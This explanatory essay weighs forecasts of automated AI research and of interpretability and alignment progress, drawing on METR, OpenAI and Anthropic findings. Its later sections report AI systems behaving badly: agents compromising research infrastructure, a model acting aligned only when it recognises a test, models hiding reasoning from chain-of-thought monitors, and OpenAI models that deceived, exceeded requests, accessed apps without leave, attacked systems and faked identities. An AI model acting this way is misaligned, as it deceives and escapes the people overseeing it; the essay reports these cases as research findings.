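Another driver is reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for correct results. It works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and METR's suite consists mostly of such tasks. A company can increase this training tenfold while it takes up a small part of the budget, but not once it takes up most of the budget. Some of the recent growth may therefore come from a temporary ramp-up, like the one at CERN's magnet suppliers, although METR's November figure gives no sign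 that it has ended.

AI systems also increasingly help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz summarises its main finding: progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR lacked decisive evidence of the cause, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

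A forecaster should stop extending the old line if one of these drivers changes:

- Companies can no longer increase their spending, chips or electricity at the recent rate, or governments and companies agree to a pause.
- Reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, and no new method replaces it as a source of rapid gains.
- AI systems take over much more of the research. In this case the old line would probably give too late a date.

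A slowdown would take longer to show up in the curve itself. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, if no new model beat the best one for six months, the best time horizon would be about a factor of three below the trend, which is more than the error bars. After a shorter gap, the shortfall could easily be noise.

### How far to trust a straight line

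The best argument for extrapolating the trend is that its slope has stayed similar despite many changes to the method. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources and changing conditions. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Ho and colleagues found a similar rate of growth using mostly different tests. People who expected a slowdown have also forecast poorly so far, and most of the forecasts above that extended the long-run trend would have been more accurate with a shorter doubling time.

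However, these findings are less independent than they look. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's programme, so they share the same tasks and scoring methods. AI companies also train their models on the kinds of work that many tests contain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the range of task lengths that mattered most at the time had only 14 tasks, so one or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The tasks were mainly in cybersecurity and machine learning, and OpenAI had openly aimed to improve at both.

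The line also applies mainly to software work that a program can score. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. At METR's November rate, that is a lag of about two years. In the November update, models did poorly on the tasks that needed judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

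*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The tenfold error in METR's 80% horizons, if it is real, could explain much of this gap. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would also amount to a delay of only about 18 months, at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If horizons on real work continue to double more slowly than horizons on tests, the delay will keep growing.

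## From test results to AI that does research

Forecasters can use METR's time horizon trend to predict when AI will reach a given test result. To predict a milestone such as automated AI research, they also have to decide which time horizon, at which success rate, would be enough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has found this hard. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon would let a company automate its coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

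The choice of required horizon has a large effect on the forecast date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer.

### Competing definitions

Companies and forecasters use at least five versions of the milestone. The last column of the table lists evidence that would show each one had been reached.

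| Milestone | Definition | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Success rates on multi-day tasks, with a count of human interventions |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment | New methods that the system chose, tested and carried into a working model |
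| Factor of two (Anthropic) | AI has doubled the pace of the company's research | A measured pace, and a credible estimate of the pace without AI |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | A trial of both arrangements |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | A contest between the two on the same computing budget |

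OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it met its goal of having the first of these, a research intern, by that month. OpenAI aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI judged its own success, using a definition of an intern that sets no minimum success rate and allows for human direction. The agents still needed that direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim of success may well be true, but forecasters can learn little from it about when the agents could work without human direction.

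The AI Futures definitions are more demanding but can't be observed directly, since no company will dismiss its researchers as an experiment. A smaller trial could come close by having two teams work for several months with equal computing power, one made up of AI systems and the other of leading researchers who agree not to use AI.

AI could also speed up research a great deal before it reaches any of the stricter milestones. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence about automation, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that could skew the replies.

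### OpenAI's record of real tasks

In November, OpenAI published figures on work its researchers had given to AI agents. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are still central to AI development.

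These figures measure something closer to the milestone than METR's test suite does, because somebody at OpenAI needed the results, but they are harder to interpret. For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success is probably hardest to define for those tasks, so the published rates may overstate how often the agents succeed.

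Researchers also gave agents longer and more high-level work as the year went on. If the two-to-four-hour tasks got harder too, the agents improved by more than the figures show. But researchers may also have learned which jobs agents do well and given them more of those. Suppose the agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and serving code, with a 25% success rate. Shifting a fifth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 11 percentage points without any improvement in the agents.

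Spending on AI rose even faster than success, but spending measures effort, not completed work. At list prices, the median researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November post.

### What two points can support

From March to October, the agents' success rate rose 23 percentage points, or about 3.3 points a month. If that pace held, the remaining 54 points would take 16.4 months, and the agents would reach 100% around February 2028.

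A straight line can't continue indefinitely, since it would pass 100% the following month. A logistic curve avoids this by extending the odds of success, p / (1 − p), instead of the success rate p. The odds nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. A success rate of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, 95% to 19, and 99% to 99. At the same rate of growth, the agents would reach 90% in February 2028, 95% in mid-2028 and 99% in mid-2029.

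The next table adds two other curves that pass exactly through both points.

| Assumption | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate keeps doubling every 7 months | Apr 2027 | May 2027 | May 2027 | Jun 2027 |
| Straight line | Aug 2027 | Nov 2027 | Jan 2028 | Feb 2028 |
| Logistic curve | Aug 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jul 2028 | Jun 2029 |
| Failure rate keeps shrinking by 30% every 7 months | Jun 2028 | Jul 2029 | Sep 2030 | May 2033 |

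The straight line and the logistic curve give the same date for reaching 80%, but their dates for 99% are 16 months apart. Each of these curves has two adjustable numbers, so each can fit two data points exactly, and the fit can't show which curve is best. A forecaster needs more data points or a reason to expect a particular shape. For example, the failure rate might fall by the same proportion each year if engineers fixed the most common causes first and each later cause took more work.

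Small errors in the two figures also shift the forecast date. If the true rates were 26% in March and 43% in October, the logistic curve reaches 90% in September 2028. If they were 20% and 49%, it reaches 90% in October 2027.

The reliability a project needs depends on how its tasks fit together. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and nobody checks them, agents that succeed at 90% of tasks will finish it correctly in only 35% of attempts. That rises to 60% if they succeed at 95% of tasks, and to 90% if they succeed at 99%. The last few percentage points of reliability therefore matter most for unchecked work of this kind, and those are also where the curves differ.

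If failures are easy to spot, a much lower success rate is enough because the agent can try again. An agent with a 46% chance of success would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model fails some tasks every time, as METR found with GPT-5. Retrying also doesn't help when nobody can judge the result.

High reliability is hard even to measure. An agent would have to complete 299 tasks in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

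OpenAI's March 2028 target is close to the date when the first forecasts for two-to-four-hour tasks reach 90% or 100%. This gives the target little support, because a research project lasts months and includes decisions that aren't four-hour tasks.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR has begun to test some of those decisions. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

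Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably below the level at which a model would be useful to METR. Two verbal grades aren't enough to estimate a growth rate, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

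Earlier tests found a similar weakness. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR (2026) was assessing the next version mainly from information provided by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

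### Whether AI already speeds up research

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace came from work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

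The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says the score rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 a year since. METR guessed that AI now causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Based on that guess, the last column below shows 80% of the increase for each estimate.

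| Basis | Pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | 1.7 times |
| The same index, other methods | 1.1–2.9 times | 1.1–2.5 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | 1.2–2.6 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The estimates also cover only well-specified tasks, so they don't measure the kind of judgement that models lacked in METR's other tests.

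The cause matters more to a forecaster than the exact pace. If AI is responsible, better models should speed up the work further, but a burst of hiring or extra computing power might not be repeated. METR judged that growth in training computation couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version omits the supporting evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions, which cover most of the key evidence, remove information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to judge how long the acceleration can last.

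METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material, so its judgement has some value even to readers who can't check it. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still disagree with its conclusions.

Even a numerical milestone left room for dispute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described AI's effect on its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought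 the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The case for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who then expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

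They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up in software research per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
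| Their full model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several rows depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data and surveys, so a mistake in those sources would move several dates together. This makes the agreement between the dates less reassuring. Most of the simple methods also ignore any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late if the trend otherwise holds.

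The full model needs more caution because, three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure leaves a rare, fast group, which is the wrong group if METR's estimate is too high. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They offer several explanations for the model's failure but reach no strong conclusion.

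Their past forecasts have moved by more than the few months that separate most rows of the table. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. According to a note in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), 2027 was their single most likely year when they published the scenario, and their medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their estimate of progress against the scenario from 65% to about 75% using data up to July.

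### The case from work inside companies

Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion on 21 November, three days after OpenAI published its task data. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found in real work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes.

Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to the 33 and 41 described earlier. They would also be smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably about two hours. METR measured about the same horizon for GPT-5 on its test suite in August 2025. By this comparison, performance on real work was about 14 months behind performance on the tests.

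Naam answers three objections in an addendum: that the benchmark index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at 80% success. If a tenth of the tasks researchers assign can't be done as described, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. No one can yet rule out that Anthropic is far ahead, because it has not published comparable data. METR's acceleration estimate comes from one company, and Naam's internal horizons come from two others.

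It is also unclear whose time the companies are counting. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take METR's testers 15 to 54 hours. This could account for much of the 33-fold gap, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend.

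Naam's evidence is strongest against forecasts that treat a long test horizon as the ability to work alone for that long. It is weaker against the November forecasts, most of which extrapolate research skill or speed. People can divide a project into short tasks, give them to agents and check the results, so research can accelerate while unaided agents still fail at most long tasks. But the Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without people, so the failures Naam describes are directly relevant to that milestone.

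### Research as a project

OpenAI's September post divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The comparison with science projects suggests that different phases need different forecasts.

| Work | Similar project work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs and troubleshooting | Repeated units | 79% success at monitoring; one team ended its help sessions for researchers |
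| Writing experimental code and running experiments | Repeated units, with some hidden rework | Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though computing power had also grown |
| Putting a new method into a main training run | Integration | OpenAI warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process |
| Choosing a research direction | An unsolved problem | High-level planning was a minimal share of agents' output; METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful |

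The amount of code and the number of experiments could rise steeply while the pace of discovery hardly changes, just as Webb's mirror segments were ready years before the telescope. A new method can work in a small experiment and fail when researchers combine it with others in a large, expensive run. Writing code that serves models may involve some of the same difficulty, since the code must work with the whole system, and agents succeeded at this work only a quarter of the time.

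One difference from a telescope is that the product can help to build its successor. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about coding, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding takes half of researchers' time and the other half is indispensable, even instant coding can only double their output. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up of the whole requires AI to do its half almost six times as fast. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress much more impressive than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. It also means that further large gains depend on AI taking over more of the other half, including the decisions it now makes badly.

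A forecaster who adds this feedback should count only additional help from AI, because the agents' improvement from March to October already includes whatever help AI gave OpenAI's researchers then. A straight line with a gain of 3.3 points a month reaches 100% in February 2028. If that monthly gain doubled every year, the growth formula would bring the date forward to October 2027.

Safety problems could instead delay the milestone. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has since called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The AI Futures dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, much as a project forecast might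 assume guaranteed funding. A forecast of when the milestone will actually arrive must also account for the chance of a slowdown.

### Observations that would separate the two views

OpenAI's next figures for two-to-four-hour tasks will help only a little. For April 2027, the straight line predicts 66%, the logistic curve 68% and the shrinking failure rate 60%, which are too close to separate with an uncertain measure. By October 2027 the predictions are 85%, 84% and 71%. Other observations could be more informative, and some could come sooner:

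- **Longer tasks without help.** If the 2027 forecast is right, agents should soon complete many multi-day research tasks with no intervention. If people still have to step in on most successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in mid-2027, the forecast is probably too early.
- **The same tasks, repeated.** A company could keep a fixed set of old research tasks, have both insiders and newcomers estimate the human time, and rerun the set with each new model. This would remove the effect of changing assignments and show how much of Naam's gap comes from the choice of human.
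- **Useful research choices.** METR's staff could start to adopt evaluations that models design, or blinded reviewers could prefer experiments chosen by AI to those chosen by good researchers. Continued failure here while coding scores rise would favour Naam.
- **Acceleration at other companies.** If AI is the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress, other developers with similar models should show it too, and the 1.4-fold figure for all developers should rise. If it stays where it is, something particular to Anthropic or its index becomes a more likely explanation.
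- **The redacted evidence.** Anthropic could let a second group of outsiders examine the same data on bottlenecks and causes. Agreement between two independent teams would strengthen the case for 2027 considerably, even if the public never saw the numbers.

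## Forecasting interpretability and alignment research

AI companies hope to automate several kinds of research, including work on making their own models safe. Anthropic's *Research* page describes two of the main fields in this work. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally so that they can explain its behaviour. Alignment researchers try to make models act as people intend and, in Anthropic's case, to keep them helpful, honest and harmless.

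Neither interpretability nor alignment research has an agreed endpoint. The genome centres knew roughly how many bases they had to sequence, but nobody knows how many concepts a large model uses or how many ways it can misbehave. The table lists measures that could be plotted as a progress curve.

| Measure | Is the total known? | Would reaching it meet the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Features extracted by sparse autoencoders | No | No, the list could still lack the dangerous ones |
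| Share of a model's activity or computation explained | Yes, 100% | Only if the explanations are true |
| Share of prompts on which circuit tracing succeeds | Only for a fixed set of prompts | No, other prompts may trigger the bad behaviour |
| Performance against simple baselines | No, it is only a comparison | No, but it shows whether a method adds anything |
| Planted goals found | Yes, the testers planted them | Only if real faults resemble planted ones |
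| Rate of misbehaviour in tests | Yes, the target is zero | Only if the model acts the same way outside tests |

### Counting features

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the numbers in the middle activations and compares them to activity in a human brain. To make them readable, researchers often train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

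x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a pattern called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength. At any moment nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as a city or a mistake in code.

In 2023 Anthropic published a dictionary of about 4,000 features for a tiny model. Seven months later it had one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. This growth is weak evidence of progress, because researchers choose a dictionary's size before they train it. The larger dictionary was also incomplete, since Claude could name every London borough but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them.

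Nobody knows what share of a real model's features a dictionary contains, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they chose. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features. Real models may be easier or harder, but the result shows that a dictionary can look rich and still miss most of the features it should contain.

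Even with a complete dictionary of features, researchers would have a lot to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. Anthropic tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation first, which gives far fewer features. A model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. The new method therefore did better on one measure and worse on the other, so a forecaster who plotted only one of them would get a misleading curve.

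Individual neurons may be a better unit to count. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In one well-known image model, for example, one neuron reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. The paper attributes most of the apparent mixing in that model to design flaws and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

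If this working hypothesis is right, the number of things interpretability has to explain is known, because anyone can count a model's neurons. Even then, somebody would have to judge whether an explanation of a neuron is good enough, and a list of what each neuron does wouldn't yet explain how they combine to produce a lie. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret designs.

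### How much an explanation covers

A coverage measure has a clear maximum, since an explanation can't cover more than 100% of a model's activity. The hard part is defining coverage so that a high score indicates understanding.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy turns a list of activations into a paragraph of text. The other sees only the paragraph and tries to reconstruct the activations. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

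FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A pair that always guesses the average activations scores 0, and a perfect pair scores 1. The pairs started at 0.3–0.4 after learning to summarise the text the model was reading. Further training raised their scores to 0.6–0.8.

The paragraphs describe the activity at one layer and leave out how the model computed it, so they don't explain 60–80% of what the model is doing. The training also rewards a paragraph only for helping the second copy, whether or not its claims are true, and some are false. Given a text about a royal dynasty, for example, the paragraph may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes were usually right and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several neighbouring words.

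The score also rises slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the training by the same factor. If a tenfold increase in steps added 0.1, going from 0.7 to 0.9 would take 100 times as many steps. A linear forecast of the score over time would be too optimistic unless the amount of training was growing exponentially.

Circuit tracing tries to explain a model's computation by mapping which features influence which others as the model produces its next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, reported that the method gave its researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even in those cases, they had explained only a small part of what the model did. A later figure of 50% would be hard to interpret, because the researchers choose the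 prompts and decide what counts as satisfying. To produce a trend usable for forecasting, they would have to fix a set of prompts in advance and let somebody else judge the explanations.

### Comparing new tools with simple ones

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the final test used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They compared the autoencoders with one of the simplest tools, a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

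The probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature from an autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did help reveal accidental patterns in the data, such as harmful and harmless prompts ending in brackets at different rates. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could do about as well at that too.

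Meanwhile, new autoencoder designs kept scoring better on the field's usual measure of progress, which was how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research as Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, warns that this score may be a poor guide to performance on tasks that people care about. A forecaster who extrapolated from these scores in 2024 would have predicted success, but Google DeepMind soon made the method a lower priority.

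### Planted goals and misbehaviour in tests

Researchers who train a hidden goal into a model can check whether others identify it correctly. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Four attempts on one model are a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 19% to 99%.

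Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents. Agents that could read its activations as text found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the training data. This makes the test more realistic, because real training data may contain no obvious sign of a problem. But the test covered only one objective, which researchers had trained into the model on purpose, and such a goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

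The rate of misbehaviour measures alignment more directly, but the model can affect it by recognising the test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

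Neither figure is the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The model that scored 0% was often behaving well because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers got the 8% after altering a model's internals, which only partly removed this awareness and may have had side effects. On a chart of misbehaviour by model, though, the 0% would have made the work look finished.

### Two companies change course

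Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. After the results on harmful requests and similar findings elsewhere, Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They still considered the tool useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but doubted that it would transform the field.

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had also given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It gives disappointing progress as one reason, and notes that the errors in autoencoders' reconstructions show no sign of going away. It now ties each project to a "proxy task" with a measurable result, such as finding a planted goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years and especially values results within two to five. The team doesn't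 rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with enough time and money.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding models' mechanisms, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that full understanding has proved difficult, while translating models' internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some monitors for its deployed models on tools that do this, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

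Two results give good reason to take the claim of tractability seriously. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The text explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In a smaller experiment, researchers took an explanation of a model's plan to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changed the word to "mouse", and fed the difference back into the model. The change worked about half the time. The explanations therefore contain real information, but they are far from reliable enough to certify that a model has no dangerous goals.

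Both changes suggest that full explanation isn't close, since the people giving up that goal know the work best. They are weaker evidence that it is impossible, because Lindsey's reasons include urgency as well as difficulty. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. The new aims are nearer and easier to check, but for a forecaster they resemble a new baseline, because much of the earlier progress, such as larger dictionaries and lower reconstruction error, doesn't count toward them.

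### Two dated aims

In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, which it called superalignment, within four years. It promised the team responsible a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that July. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to do the rest of the work. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

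The original deadline is July 2027, seven months away. OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher, able to work on alignment among other things, by March 2028. Even if OpenAI meets that date, it will finish the first tool in its 2023 plan eight months after it expected to solve the whole problem. No evidence available in 2023 could have supported a four-year forecast, because the goal needed methods nobody had found and OpenAI published no measure of how far it had to go.

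Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a narrower target in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more confident over a longer period, writing that he would bet strongly on something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years.

If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the target, since it doesn't yet trust these tools as a main defence. If it means before the year ends, the company has about 13 months left. The target's wording makes even a success hard to confirm, because nobody can tell whether a tool has found most of a model's problems without a list of them all, and no such list exists.

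### New models can undo old results

Unlike the human genome, which stayed the same while the centres sequenced it, AI models change every few months, and a method that works on one may fail on the next.

One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI built Astra with a new architecture, which could let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Tools that read activations don't depend on written reasoning, but they also need work for each model. The text-producing pairs start as copies of the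 model they explain, so a new model requires a new pair.

A simple calculation shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose researchers add 10 points of understanding during each generation of models, and 70% of their existing understanding carries over to the next. They will have 10 points after one generation, 17 after two, 21.9 after three and 25.3 after four. In general, if a is the gain per generation and s the share that survives, the total approaches

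a / (1 − s)

which here is 33 points. The researchers never slow down, but they also never reach 34. To pass 80 points at the same pace, they would need more than 87.5% of their results to survive each change of model. A constant-rate forecast from the first generation would have promised 80 points after eight.

Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new version was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back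 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra had already carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also created fake identities to deceive software developers.

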